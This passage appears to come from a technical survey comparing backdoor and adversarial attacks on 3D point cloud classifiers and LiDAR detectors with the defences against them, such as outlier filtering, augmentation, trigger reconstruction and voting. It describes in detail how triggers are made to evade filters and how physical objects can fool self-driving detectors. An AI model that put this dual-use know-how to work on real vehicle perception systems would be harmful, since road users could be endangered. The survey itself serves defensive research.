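APC reached 85.0% against SI-ADV on PointNet, compared with 72.7% for SOR, even though SI-ADV was not among the training attacks. On DGCNN, APC and IF-Defense both reached 82.4%. APC's main advantage over IF-Defense may be speed, since APC takes 0.002 seconds per cloud and IF-Defense takes 3.2.

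Jung and colleagues claim that APC consistently outperforms the other defences on classifiers it was not trained with. Their results for PointNet contradict this, since APC trained with either of the other networks reached 77.2%, while IF-Defense reached 80.6%.

None of the published comparisons includes an attacker who knows about APC. Unlike SOR, the purifier is an ordinary neural network with usable gradients, and it lacks the randomness that Sun and colleagues rely on in PointDP. APC's accuracy against such an attacker could be much lower.

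Results for these attacks are especially hard to compare across papers. For SOR against SI-ADV with DGCNN on ModelNet40, Huang and colleagues report 6.2%, the PWAVEP paper 61.79% and the APC paper 74.9%. These differences are far larger than the gaps between most of the defences, so only comparisons within a paper are informative.

### What each method needs

| Method | Data | Training | Access to the classifier | Loss on clean ModelNet40 clouds (points) |
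|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCVaR | None | None | Gradients for every cloud | About 1.5 (single pass) or 5 (twenty steps) |
| PWAVEP | None, or a small validation set | None | Gradients and features for every cloud | About 1 |
| PointDP | Clean clouds | Diffusion network and encoder | None | 4.9 on average |
| Ada3Diff | Clean clouds, also used to set the noise levels | Diffusion network | None | 2.1 to 5.1 |
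| APC | Clean clouds, their labels and attacked copies | Small correction network | Gradients and features, during training only | 1.0 to 2.7 |

A learned purifier also depends on training data that resemble the clouds it will receive. Jung and colleagues found that IF-Defense lowered PointNet's clean accuracy on the real scans of ScanObjectNN from 80.4% to 43.3%. With APC, which they trained on ScanObjectNN itself, clean accuracy was 80.6%.

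This dependence matters more when the classifier may contain a backdoor. If the defender trains a purifier on the same poisoned dataset as the classifier, the purifier may learn to treat the trigger as part of a normal object and leave it in place. PointCVaR and PWAVEP avoid this risk because they need no training, but they rely on gradients from the backdoored classifier.

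## Triggers that add no points, and defences that do not delete any

Deleting points can stop a backdoor if the trigger consists of particular points, like PointBA's sphere or PCBA's cluster. But an attacker can make the trigger a property of the whole cloud, such as its orientation or the spacing of its points. Every point then carries part of the trigger, so a filter that deletes 8% of the points leaves the trigger in the other 92%.

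### Rotation triggers

PointBA has a second version that adds no sphere. The attacker rotates some training objects by 10 degrees around the vertical axis and labels them as the target class. ModelNet objects share a standard orientation, so a network can learn to recognise the rotation. Rotating an object creates no outliers for SOR to delete. When Gao and colleagues applied SOR during training with PointNet++ on ModelNet10, the rotation trigger's success rate was 98.6%, compared with 98.3% without it.

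Rotation augmentation, which turns every training object by a random angle, works much better. Gao and colleagues tried three ranges of random angles. The random turn also applies to the poisoned objects, which have already been through the 10-degree turn:

| Random turn in training | Range of clean objects | Range of poisoned objects | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° to 10° | 0° to 10° | 10° to 20° | 97.5 |
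| 0° to 20° | 0° to 20° | 10° to 30° | 11.7 |
| 0° to 360° | any angle | any angle | 3.4 |

With the narrowest range, the angles of clean and poisoned objects don't overlap, so the network can still separate them. With the middle range, an object turned by 10 degrees looks like a clean object. Augmentation therefore works when it reproduces the trigger on objects with correct labels.

The supplement to *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports a similar drop for DGCNN on ModelNet40, where rotation augmentation cut the attack success rate from 89.83% to 2.66%. An average class makes up 2.5% of the test set, so if the rate includes objects that already belong to the target class, correct classifications alone could explain the remaining successes. Random jitter, scaling and shifting didn't weaken the trigger.

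Augmentation has to happen during training, so it cannot help someone who receives a finished classifier. It also leaves the attacker's false labels in the training set. In Gao and colleagues' tests on ModelNet10, applying SOR during training cut the success rate of PointBA's sphere from 100% to 17.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.2% to 84.4%. The false labels probably caused this fall, since they remained on 10% of the training objects after SOR removed the spheres. Accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points when the same filter was used against a trigger it could not remove, which suggests that SOR itself did little harm.

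### Local deformations and spectral patches

Gao and colleagues designed the IRBA attack to keep working after both SOR and rotation. It bends the object smoothly, by slightly different amounts in different places, and uses the same procedure for every poisoned object. Ordinary augmentation is very unlikely to produce that deformation. IRBA succeeded in 90.5% to 99.2% of cases across three datasets and four networks. With SOR and rotation augmentation together, it still succeeded in 73.3% to 98.8%, while the rotation trigger's success rate fell below 15% in every case.

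A heavier mix of augmentations does weaken IRBA. On ModelNet10, its success rate fell to 47.5% when training combined SOR, two kinds of rotation, scaling, shifting, random deletion and jitter. Gao and colleagues also tested a defender who knows the type of deformation but not its settings, and who applies random deformations of that type to the training objects. The attack then succeeded in 55.4% to 90.9% of cases, depending on the ranges the defender chose. Random deformations rarely come close to the attacker's, whereas random rotations can easily cover a 10-degree turn.

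*Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness* describes SPBA, an attack that selects small patches where the surface is already complicated, such as the flowers in a vase. It expresses each patch as a mixture of frequencies on a graph linking neighbouring points, makes the same slight change to the frequencies of every selected patch, and converts them back to coordinates. This moves an average of 452 of 1,024 points, but only by small distances. On ModelNet40, the average Chamfer distance from the clean clouds was 0.0011, compared with 0.0041 for PointBA's sphere and 0.0185 for IRBA.

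The same paper compares these triggers with IBAPC, an earlier attack that alters the frequencies of the whole cloud. The tests used PointNet++ on ModelNet40, with SOR applied to the test clouds and the augmentations applied in training:

| Attack success (%) | No defence | SOR | Rotation, one axis | Rotation, three axes | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA's sphere | 98.87 | 46.47 | 98.95 | 99.11 | 98.70 |
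| Rotation | 96.68 | 95.46 | 7.66 | 30.51 | 95.06 |
| IRBA | 98.26 | 97.30 | 97.69 | 92.79 | 90.03 |
| IBAPC | 95.58 | 95.13 | 95.90 | 95.94 | 91.65 |
| SPBA | 97.97 | 97.36 | 98.22 | 97.24 | 95.01 |

SOR weakens only the sphere, and rotation augmentation stops only the rotation trigger. But SPBA and IBAPC require a more powerful attacker than the other three, one who controls the training, because both train the trigger and the classifier together. A victim who outsources training to such an attacker may not be able to choose the augmentation.

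The two papers report different ratings for how visible IRBA is. Gao and colleagues asked 20 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that someone had modified a cloud, and IRBA averaged 2.4 on ModelNet40. In a similar study in the SPBA paper, IRBA averaged 4.05 and SPBA 1.53. Participants in the later study saw the clean original beside the altered versions, which makes any deformation easier to notice, but someone inspecting a training set normally has no original for comparison.

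### Triggers in reflected intensity and point spacing

LiDAR scanners record each point's position and its intensity, which is how strongly it reflects the laser. SRBA, the attack in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, adds the same amount to the intensity of many points and leaves every coordinate unchanged. ModelNet has no intensity values, so there SRBA shifts the surface normals, the directions in which the surface faces. Neither version can affect a classifier that reads only coordinates, such as those in the PointCVaR tests.

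These results are for PointNet on KITTI, where all the defences acted during training. MirrorAttack passes the cloud through a network that rebuilds it, and uses the resulting slight distortions as its trigger. The last column adds rotation about all axes, scaling, shifting, random deletion and jitter.

| Attack success (%) | No defence | SOR | SOR and rotation | All seven operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
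| PointBA's sphere | 99.91 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 4.47 |
| Rotation | 62.76 | 61.65 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| IRBA | 74.26 | 70.81 | 70.69 | 21.56 |
| MirrorAttack | 86.05 | 75.36 | 75.90 | 3.82 |
| SRBA | 98.68 | 99.16 | 99.48 | 99.57 |

SRBA is unaffected because none of the seven operations changes the intensity values. IRBA does worse here than in its own paper even without a defence. The attacker poisoned 5% of the training set instead of 10%, and the network may also miss a subtle deformation in real scans.

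The SRBA paper also tests a defence that adds random noise to the intensity or normals of every cloud during training. The attack still succeeded 73% to 84% of the time when it shifted these values at 200 to 800 points, but only 39.3% of the time on ModelNet10 and 32.9% on KITTI when it shifted them at all 1,024 points. The noise may work like rotation augmentation. If it moves all the values in a cloud together, it sometimes reproduces a shift of the whole cloud, but never a shift of only some points.

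*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* describes UAtt3D, an attack that uses the spacing of the points as its trigger. It redistributes the points evenly over the object's surface, so the triggered cloud looks better than a normal one. When people picked the best of four pictures of an object, they chose the attacked version in 80.6% of the questions that included it, but an unaltered version in only 19.3%. People checking the data by eye would therefore tend to approve the poisoned samples.

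With DGCNN on ModelNet40, UAtt3D succeeded in 92.06% of cases without a defence and 91.82% with rotation augmentation. SOR changed the success rate only slightly for any number of neighbours from 2 to 65, as expected when no point lies far from the others.

Resampling the triggered clouds rarely weakened the attack much, although it should make the points less even. After random sampling, the attack still succeeded in 95.55% of cases on DGCNN and 98.50% on PointNet++. Of the eight combinations of network and resampling method, only adding interpolated points on PointNet++ had much effect, lowering the rate to 66.15%. According to the supplement, this is because the attack does not depend on perfectly even spacing.

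These tests resampled only the attacked clouds. Evenly resampling some clean training objects while keeping their correct labels would be closer to rotation augmentation, because even spacing would then appear in every class. The augmentation tests in the supplement do not include this.

### STONE and the number of deletions

*STONE* uses spheres again, but it replaces some of the object's points with the sphere's points, so the total stays the same. Its main purpose is to give the attacker several target classes, with the sphere's position determining which class the model predicts. With four targets and 1% of the training set poisoned, attacks on PointNet on ModelNet40 succeeded in 94.4% of cases on average with single spheres and 99.4% with pairs.

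The SOR tests show how much a deletion filter depends on the number of points it removes. Each sphere contains about ten points, and this version of SOR deletes a fixed number from every cloud. The results are for one target class on ShapeNet:

| Neighbours compared | Points deleted | Success with one sphere (%) | Success with two spheres (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 15.1 | 99.8 |
| 15 | 10 | 19.0 | 100.0 |
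| 15 | 8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Deleting eight points leaves at least two points of a single sphere, and the attack succeeds every time. Deleting ten can remove the whole sphere, but at most half the points in a pair of spheres. Multi-step PointCVaR deletes about 60 points, which would be enough to remove both spheres if it found them.

### What a risk-based filter might find

None of these tests used a filter that deletes points by risk, and PointCVaR's backdoor tests used only PointBA's sphere trigger. The closest evidence comes from visualizations of which points influence the classifier's output.

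The SPBA paper marks the 40 most influential points using Zheng and colleagues' saliency maps. The map clearly reveals the sphere that PointBA uses as its trigger, but with SPBA the marked points are distributed much as they are in a clean model. The SRBA paper reports a similar result with Grad-CAM, another gradient-based map. Grad-CAM locates PointBA's sphere, but for SRBA the influential points are sparse and scattered, as they are for clean clouds.

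PointCVaR relies on a few points having unusually high risk, and these pictures suggest that SPBA and SRBA don't produce such points. SPBA moves 452 points on average, so even if a single pass deleted 82 points and all of them were altered, about 370 altered points would remain. If the trigger is a rotation, deformation or change of spacing, nearly all the remaining points would still carry it.

This doesn't prove that deletion would fail, because a network may respond to only a few of the altered points. SPBA still succeeded 97.38% of the time when the attacker altered a single patch of 32 points, and PointCVaR could in principle delete all 32. SRBA succeeded about 80% of the time with only 100 shifted points. Attacks that change fewer points may therefore be easier for a filter to stop.

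PointCVaR also cannot filter the data during training as SOR did, because it needs a trained classifier to calculate risks. A defender could train a classifier on the suspect data, filter the data with it and train again, but the first classifier would already contain the backdoor.

### Reconstructing the trigger from the classifier

A defender can also examine the classifier itself before using it. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021) try to reconstruct the trigger from the network's behaviour. The defender needs the classifier's parameters and a few clean clouds of each class (ten in their tests), but not the training data or a clean classifier for comparison.

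The method relies on a property of PCBA, which the same group designed. A cluster's position matters much more than its shape, so the defender can search for a position with a single added point:

1. For each class $s$, find a position $c$ where one added point makes at least 90% of the clean clouds of that class get a wrong label. Among such positions, prefer those closest to the objects.
2. Take the most common wrong label as the suspected target class.
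3. For each cloud separately, find the closest position at which one added point produces that label.
4. Combine the results into one number for each class, and test whether the largest is abnormally high.

The first step minimises

$$\sum_{X\in D_s}\Bigl[h_s(X\cup\{c\})-\max_{k\ne s}h_k(X\cup\{c\})\Bigr]+\lambda\sum_{X\in D_s}d(c,X),$$

where $D_s$ is the set of clean clouds of class $s$, $h_k$ is the classifier's score for class $k$, and $d(c,X)$ is the distance from the added point to the nearest point of the object. The first sum falls as the correct class loses its lead, and the second keeps the point close to the objects.

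A close position alone is weak evidence of a backdoor. Some classes are so similar that one well-placed point can turn one into the other in a clean classifier, which Xiang and colleagues call an intrinsic backdoor. Such a point usually lies close to objects of the target class too, and its best position varies from cloud to cloud. The test statistic takes both facts into account:

$$r(s)=w(s)\,\frac{r_t(s)}{r_s(s)}$$

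Here $r_s$ is the average distance from the position to objects of class $s$, and $r_t$ is the average distance to objects of the suspected target class. The factor $w$, scaled to run from 0 to 1, measures how well the separate positions from the third step agree in direction with the common one. These invented numbers illustrate the calculation:

| Case | $r_s$ | $r_t$ | $w$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
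| Planted backdoor | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Intrinsic backdoor | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

To decide whether the largest value is abnormal, the method fits a gamma distribution to the other values. It leaves out every class with the same suspected target, since a backdoor often spreads to source classes the attacker did not choose. If $G$ is the fitted cumulative distribution and $m$ values remain, the p-value is $1-G(r_{\max})^m$. With 38 values, a largest value at the 99th percentile has a p-value of 0.32, because the largest of 38 ordinary values often reaches that level. At the 99.99th percentile, the p-value is 0.004.

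Xiang and colleagues tested the method on nine classifiers with PCBA backdoors and nine clean ones, all trained on ModelNet40. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, it detected eight of the nine backdoors, identified the correct target class for all eight, and raised no false alarms. The backdoor it missed had a p-value of 0.054. If the method had used only the distance to the source class, without the extra terms, it would have detected seven backdoors and raised four false alarms.

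Eighteen classifiers are a small sample, and all nine backdoors used the same kind of cluster. The method looks only for an added point, so it cannot represent a rotation, a deformation, a change in intensity or even spacing. It may also be less reliable against a sphere that works on every class, because up to 39 of the 40 classes could then have the same suspected target, leaving one value to fit the distribution. STONE's several targets could also distort the fit, because classes affected by one backdoor would count as normal when the method tests another.

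A positive result doesn't repair the classifier. Lan and colleagues point out that someone still has to find the poisoned samples and retrain. A user without the training data can only reject the classifier.

### Detecting triggered inputs from stable predictions

Other defences are meant to detect triggered inputs to a classifier that may contain a backdoor. They rely on the fact that a strong trigger often still works after the rest of the cloud has changed.

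STRIP, a method from 2019, overlays a suspect cloud with several clean clouds and measures the entropy of the classifier's predictions:

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k$$

With 40 classes, entropy is 3.69 when every class is equally likely and about 0.09 when one class has 99% probability and the others share the rest. A chair overlaid with a car and then with a plant should give uncertain or changing predictions. If a sphere makes the classifier output "toilet" every time, the entropy stays low, which reveals the trigger.

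The SRBA paper found that STRIP can distinguish clouds with PointBA's sphere from clean ones, but cannot distinguish those with SRBA's trigger. STRIP overlays the tested cloud with clean clouds, whose points have normal intensity values. These points disturb SRBA's intensity shift, so the predictions vary as they do for a clean cloud. *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* reports that UAtt3D also resists STRIP, perhaps because the points are no longer evenly spaced when two clouds are overlaid.

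PointCRT, which Hu and colleagues published in 2023, corrupts the suspect cloud instead of overlaying it. The defender applies different corruptions at increasing strength and records whether the predicted label changes. A second, nonlinear classifier then decides whether the pattern of changes is abnormal. According to Lan and colleagues, the method needs no knowledge of the trigger or the network's internals, but it needs clean samples for reference. A defender with only a poisoned dataset therefore cannot use it.

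The SPBA paper tested PointCRT on several triggers and reports its F1 score and area under the curve (AUC). The F1 score is high only if PointCRT finds most triggered clouds and raises few false alarms. The AUC is the probability that PointCRT rates a random triggered cloud as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Trigger | F1 (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PointBA's sphere | 95.94 | 97.52 |
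| IBAPC | 92.84 | 92.93 |
| Rotation | 72.89 | 77.76 |

IBAPC adds no points and survives SOR, but PointCRT detects it almost as well as it detects the sphere. A trigger that escapes deletion can therefore still be detected because its predictions are too stable. The rotation trigger was the hardest to detect, followed by SPBA. Rotation augmentation would complement PointCRT well because it stops the rotation trigger. These tests did not include SRBA or UAtt3D. SRBA may be a difficult case, because corruptions that change only coordinates would leave the trigger intact, but ordinary changes in the object's shape might make its predictions unstable.

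A defender who has the training set can use similar ideas to help remove poisoned samples before training. FLARE (2025) looks for unusual activations across the network's layers, divides the samples into two clusters and flags the more stable cluster. With DGCNN on ModelNet40, it found 62.0% of the samples with a rotation trigger, 56.9% with PointBA's sphere, 48.0% with IRBA, 38.0% with IBAPC and 29.8% with SPBA.

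Removing only some of the poisoned samples may not be enough. SPBA poisoned 10% of the training set, so FLARE would leave poisoned samples equal to about 7% of the original set. In a separate test with PointNet++, SPBA succeeded 96.27% of the time with only 2.5% of the training set poisoned. UAtt3D still succeeded 87.19% of the time against a network trained on a dataset cleaned by Spectral Signatures, an older method of this kind that looks for unusual samples in the network's features.

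### CloudFort's vote over partial clouds

CloudFort, by Lan and colleagues, tries to recover the correct label from the backdoored classifier. It requires no clean data, training or gradients, only the classifier's labels for the whole cloud and 32 partial copies of it:

1. Divide the space around the cloud into eight equal parts with three planes. Make eight copies, each without the points in one of the parts.
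2. Do the same with the planes turned by 45 degrees about the x-axis, then the y-axis, then the z-axis. This gives four groups of eight copies.
3. Classify all the copies. Let $\gamma$ be the number of groups in which the labels disagree, and $\delta$ the number of different labels across all 32 copies.
4. Assume that the cloud has a trigger if $\gamma=3$ and $\delta<4$, or if $\gamma=4$ and $\delta<5$. Otherwise, keep the classifier's label for the whole cloud.
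5. If there seems to be a trigger, output the label whose number of votes is closest to four.

Suppose a chair carries a small cluster that makes the classifier output "toilet". In each group, seven copies still contain the cluster and one does not. The votes are 28 for "toilet" and four for "chair", so $\gamma=4$ and $\delta=2$. CloudFort treats the input as triggered and outputs "chair", the label with exactly four votes, whereas an ordinary majority vote would have chosen "toilet".

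$\delta$ has upper limits because deleting part of a clean object can also change its label. If the copies of a lamp receive five different labels, the cause is more likely to be missing parts than a trigger, because a trigger would push most predictions towards one class.

The rule could still make mistakes on clean objects. If a dresser got 27 votes for "dresser" and five for "night stand", with disagreement in at least three groups, CloudFort would treat the object as triggered and output "night stand". It could also miss a real trigger if the planes cut through the cluster in two of the four groups and half the cluster still worked as a trigger. In that case, $\gamma$ would be at most 2, and CloudFort would keep the wrong label.

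Lan and colleagues tested the method on PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN, using ModelNet40 and eight pairs of source and target classes. They measured how often triggered clouds got the attacker's label, how often they got their original label, and accuracy on clean clouds. They report that the method strongly resisted the attack without compromising clean accuracy. But every attack used PCBA with one compact cluster of 32 points, which matches the method's assumptions.

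CloudFort's main assumption, that removing part of a cloud can remove the trigger, fails when the trigger covers the whole cloud. Removing one-eighth of the space from a rotated chair leaves the rest rotated, so all 32 copies may get the attacker's label. CloudFort would then treat the cloud as clean because the labels agree. STONE's pairs of spheres could cause the same problem, because removing the part that contains one sphere may leave the other.

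### Rebuilding the cloud, or certifying the label

The SPBA paper mentions another defence, cross-modal restoration, but reports no tests of it. This defence removes a trigger by reconstructing the cloud with cues from a different kind of data. Because reconstruction replaces the attacker's points instead of choosing which to keep, it could in principle undo a deformation or an even spacing of points. It might not undo a rotation unless the other data show which way the object should face.

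PointGuard offers a guarantee instead. Lan and colleagues describe it as classifying many random subsets of a cloud and taking a majority vote, which provably limits the effect of altered points. If an attacker alters $m$ of $n$ points and each subset contains $k$ points, the share of subsets without any altered point is

$$\binom{n-m}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

For $n=1{,}024$ and $k=16$, about 15% of the subsets contain at least one of ten altered points. In the worst case, the votes from all those subsets move from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by about 30 percentage points. A label with a larger lead on the unaltered cloud is therefore safe, whatever the attacker does with those ten points. This reasoning holds even if the classifier has a backdoor, so it would also cover a very small trigger, provided that the classifier still labels the unaltered subsets well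 enough.

The guarantee becomes useless as the trigger grows. If 51 points were altered, the most that PointBA's sphere uses, about 56% of the subsets would contain at least one of them. With SPBA's 452, more than 99.9% would, and a rotation affects every subset. Smaller subsets contain fewer altered points, but they also show less of the object. Lan and colleagues say that PointGuard often lowers accuracy on normal clouds too much for practical use.

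## From single objects to driving scenes

Nearly all the tests so far used single-object clouds of about 1,024 evenly spaced points, and a classifier that gives each cloud one label. The HDL-64E, the car-mounted LiDAR sensor used for the KITTI dataset, produces around 100,000 points ten times a second, according to *LiSnowNet* (2022). Each scan covers the road, buildings and many objects, so a car needs a detector instead of a classifier. For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box with a position, size, direction, class and confidence score. The system ignores boxes whose confidence is below a chosen threshold.

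Distant objects return very few points because the laser beams spread out. Zhang, Hou and Yuan (2022) note in *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* that the Waymo driving dataset includes labelled objects with only one to five points. Losing three points could therefore erase a distant pedestrian, even though a ModelNet chair hardly changes when it loses 5% of its points.

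### MIRAGE, a backdoor in a detector

*MIRAGE* (Parsons and Li, 2026) describes a clean-label backdoor that makes a detector report pedestrians and cyclists as cars. The attacker can't change labels or see the victim's detector, but can place an object beside some of the cars that a data-collection vehicle records. The label "car" remains correct in those scenes, and the detector learns to associate the object with cars.

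Parsons and Li tested the attack in simulation by inserting points directly into KITTI scans. The trigger is a compact cluster that starts as a random sphere with a radius of one metre. They adjusted its points to make a substitute detector report a car there. They added the cluster to 16 of 3,260 training frames (0.5%) and used the modified data to train PointPillars, a detector that sorts points into vertical columns. They then placed the trigger on 100 pedestrians and 100 cyclists. An attack succeeded if the detector missed the person and reported a car within three metres of the trigger.

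For comparison, they repeated the experiment using a random sphere with the same size and number of points. They also tested SECOND, a detector that sorts points into small cubes.

| Outcome for triggered pedestrians and cyclists (%) | Random sphere | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars: reported as a car | 42.0 | 73.0 |
| PointPillars: missed, with no car reported | 58.0 | 26.0 |
| SECOND: reported as a car, confidence threshold 0.1 | 56.5 | 47.5 |
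| SECOND: reported as a car, confidence threshold 0.5 | 8.0 | 25.5 |

On PointPillars, both triggers made the detector miss almost everyone, and optimising the trigger mainly increased how often the detector reported a car instead. On SECOND, the optimised trigger produced fewer false cars than the random sphere at the low confidence threshold but more at the high one. The two detectors' results are not directly comparable because, for SECOND, Parsons and Li altered 10% of the training frames, used a larger trigger and accepted cars up to five metres away.

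The 73% success rate is less certain than it looks, because Parsons and Li trained each model only once and so couldn't measure how much the rate varies between training runs. They also tried 360 combinations of settings on PointPillars, and the 73% comes from one of the stronger combinations. The median success rate for triggers of the same density was 33%.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the backdoor, because the published results do not include a test of the trigger on a cleanly trained detector. A dense cluster of points on top of a pedestrian might confuse any detector, and the substitute model already detected the optimised cluster as a car. Training on altered frames does seem to contribute, because the success rate rose with their share of the data before levelling off at 5% to 10%.

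The poisoned PointPillars also did worse than the original model on normal scenes. Its mean average precision (mAP), which is high only if a detector finds most objects with few false detections, was 6.1 percentage points lower. Parsons and Li attribute this to the extra training, since the model trained with random spheres lost 7.7 points. But that model also trained on altered frames, so extra training on clean frames would have been a better comparison.

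Parsons and Li have not built the trigger or tested it with a real sensor. Their simulation adds the same 1,000 points at any distance, whereas a real object would return fewer points from further away and would block some of the beams from reaching what is behind it.

### Would a point filter remove the trigger?

Parsons and Li argue that existing filters would struggle with MIRAGE, but they did not test any defences. Other work gives their argument some support, but parts of it are overstated.

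Geometric filters would probably keep the trigger. Its 1,000 points sit in 250 groups of four near-copies, only millimetres apart. With the usual setting of two neighbours, SOR would rate them among the most tightly packed points in the scan. Merging the near-copies would not solve the problem, because the attack's median success rate without copying was still 28%.

They also cite Lan and colleagues' claim that outlier filters have limited effect on backdoor triggers, which the multi-step PointCVaR results contradict.

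A more serious objection is that deletion removes some of the few points that pedestrians and cyclists return. Work on falling snow supports this. SOR and ROR delete isolated points, which in real scans include both snowflakes and points on distant objects. *4DenoiseNet* (2022) concludes that the two filters are unsuitable for removing bad-weather noise from LiDAR scans because they delete distant points. With ROR set to require four neighbours, as in the PointCVaR tests, an object with four points would disappear unless another surface was close by.

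*DSOR* (2021) adapts SOR by making the threshold grow with distance from the sensor:

$$T_d=(\mu+\alpha\sigma)\times r\times \text{distance}$$

Here $\mu+\alpha\sigma$ is SOR's ordinary threshold and $r$ is a constant. If $\mu+\alpha\sigma$ is 0.3 metres and $r$ is 0.05 per metre, the threshold is 0.15 metres for a point 10 metres away and 0.9 metres for a point 60 metres away. This keeps more of the distant points, but distant outliers are also more likely to pass the filter.

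According to *CNN-based Lidar Point Cloud De-Noising in Adverse Weather* (2019), even a version of ROR whose radius grows with distance deletes more points the further they are from the sensor, because it discards single reflections that have no neighbours. This shortens the sensor's useful range, which matters most at high speed.

### Outlier removal on full KITTI scenes

Parsons and Li add that purification methods were designed for clouds of a few thousand points and their behaviour on full scenes is largely unknown. Zhang, Hou and Yuan, whom they cite, provide some evidence. They attacked eight detectors on KITTI and measured each one's mAP under attack as a share of its mAP on clean scans. Their outlier filter divides the scan into 20 clusters and deletes points unusually far from the centre of their cluster. This filter is cruder than SOR because a cluster may cover a large part of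 the street. They also tested random sampling that kept 95% of the points.

| Average share of clean mAP that remains (%) | No defence | Outlier filter | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 164 points added | 81.9 | 83.6 | 85.1 |
| Points moved by up to 10 cm | 47.3 | 47.8 | 51.7 |
| 2% of points deleted | 62.3 | 60.8 | 62.0 |

The outlier filter has little effect on average, and random sampling does better against all three attacks. However, the filter's effect varies widely between detectors. Against added points, it raised the result for PointRCNN, which processes raw points, from 72.9% to 86.2%. It slightly lowered the results for PointPillars and SECOND, the two detectors that MIRAGE targets.

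When the attacker took the filter into account while moving points, the eight detectors kept an average of 44.2% of their clean mAP, which is less than they kept without any filter. These tests used adversarial points and not backdoors, so they don't show whether the filter would remove a trigger.

No comparable test of PointCVaR on driving scenes seems to exist. *Hi-ALPS* (2025), which measures the robustness of six LiDAR detectors, lists SOR and the removal of high-gradient points among the defences for single objects. For whole scenes, it lists defences based on physical properties such as distance and occlusion.

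PointCVaR would need some changes to work with a detector. It calculates risks from one number, the scoring function's output, so someone would have to decide how to combine the outputs for many boxes. A bigger problem is that it deletes a fixed share of the points. If a scan of 100,000 points contains ten people and vehicles with 300 points each, PointCVaR's default multi-step setting would delete about 5,000 points. That is enough to remove MIRAGE's trigger, but it is also more than the 3,000 points on all ten objects. Points on the road and buildings probably affect the boxes less than points on the objects do, so the filter might delete most of the points the detector needs.

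The deletion attack by Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggests how harmful this could be. It removes the points with the largest gradients over ten rounds, recalculating the gradients each round, much like multi-step PointCVaR without the geometric score. Deleting only 2% of the points reduced mAP to 62.3% of its clean value on average, and to between 48% and 68% for individual detectors. On single ModelNet40 objects, twenty-step PointCVaR deletes about 6% of the points but lowers accuracy only from around 90% to 85%.

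The comparison isn't exact, because the attack calculates gradients from the true boxes, while a filter would have only the detector's predictions. On clean scenes that the detector handles well, the two should be similar. A risk-based filter for scenes would therefore probably need to limit how many points it deletes from each object.

*ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of LiDAR attacks, finds that detectors more robust to injected points tend to be less robust to removed ones. The relationship is strong ($R^2 = 0.87$). A detector chosen because it tolerates stray points may therefore be among the most affected when a filter deletes genuine points.

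Speed is another constraint. In *FlakeOut* (2022), a study of wind-blown snow, radius outlier removal took 425 seconds on six processor cores for scans of about 16.5 million points. At the same rate, 100,000 points would take 2.6 seconds, but a car's next scan arrives after 0.1 seconds. Filtering a car's scan may be faster than this estimate, because the *FlakeOut* scans came from a stationary scanner and may have more neighbours to check around each point. Faster filters exist, including one described in *LIORNet* (2026) that first flattens the scan into a two-dimensional image. Multi-step PointCVaR would have to run the detector forwards and backwards twenty times for every scan.

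### Triggers and objects in the real world

The best physical evidence on backdoors comes from *MOBA* (Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues, 2025). They trained detectors on KITTI after adding a simulated trigger to 15% of the data and shrinking the labelled bounding boxes of the triggered vehicles. They then attached a small, flat plate to a real vehicle and recorded about 500 LiDAR and camera samples at different distances and angles.

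The attack's success rate was between 90.2% and 94.0% on three LiDAR detectors. Two earlier attacks, which Chaturvedi and colleagues adapted to use the same kind of plate, reached 34.3% to 49.7%. These rates are not comparable with MIRAGE's, because they measure how much the boxes shrank. The rate on one detector fell from 93.9% to 70% when 5% of the training data was altered instead of 15%.

The plate's surface, which affects the intensity of the returns, made a large difference. On a detector that combines LiDAR with camera images, the attack reached 95.9% with the chosen coating but only 46% to 51% with similar-looking paper versions. Geometry also mattered, since the attack still reached 81.6% on that detector when the simulated trigger had no intensity values.

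Chaturvedi and colleagues did not test any defences. SOR would probably keep the plate, because the plate's points are close together on the vehicle's surface. A filter that deletes high-risk points might remove the plate, but it could also remove much of the vehicle.

MOBA works with a real object but requires false labels and many altered samples. MIRAGE requires neither, but it has not been tested physically. *BadFusion* (2024) puts the trigger in the camera image rather than the point cloud, so no point filter can remove it.

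Physical objects can also fool detectors whose training has not been tampered with. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), researchers 3D-printed an object designed to escape detection and recorded it from a moving car. The LiDAR system of Baidu Apollo, a self-driving platform, missed the object in all 36 frames. It detected an ordinary box in 12 of 18 frames and missed it in the other 6.

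Such objects may work only under certain conditions. *LiDAttack* (2024) tested printed objects indoors and outdoors and found that they fooled detectors only over a small range of angles. They also worked less well at close range, where the target vehicle returns more points. In simulation, *OBJVanish* (2025) found that changing a single object did not produce an attack that worked across detectors, but combinations of objects were more effective.

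Defences for driving scenes often look for signs of a particular attack. CARLO, described in *Hi-ALPS*, checks whether points obey the laws of occlusion. If a scan shows a car but also the road that the car should hide from the laser, some of the car's points are probably fake. *MirrorGuard* (2026) deletes false points that mirrors create in a vehicle's LiDAR scan, and describes itself as the first software-only defence to do this point by point. Xiao, Pan and colleagues, in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, criticise earlier defences that remove statistical outliers as too specific to one attack or too dependent on fixed rules.

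Occlusion checks might catch MIRAGE in simulation because its added points don't block any beams. But a solid trigger on a real pedestrian would cast a normal LiDAR shadow. The detector would then have to ignore a real object, and deleting the trigger's points might also delete part of the person carrying it.
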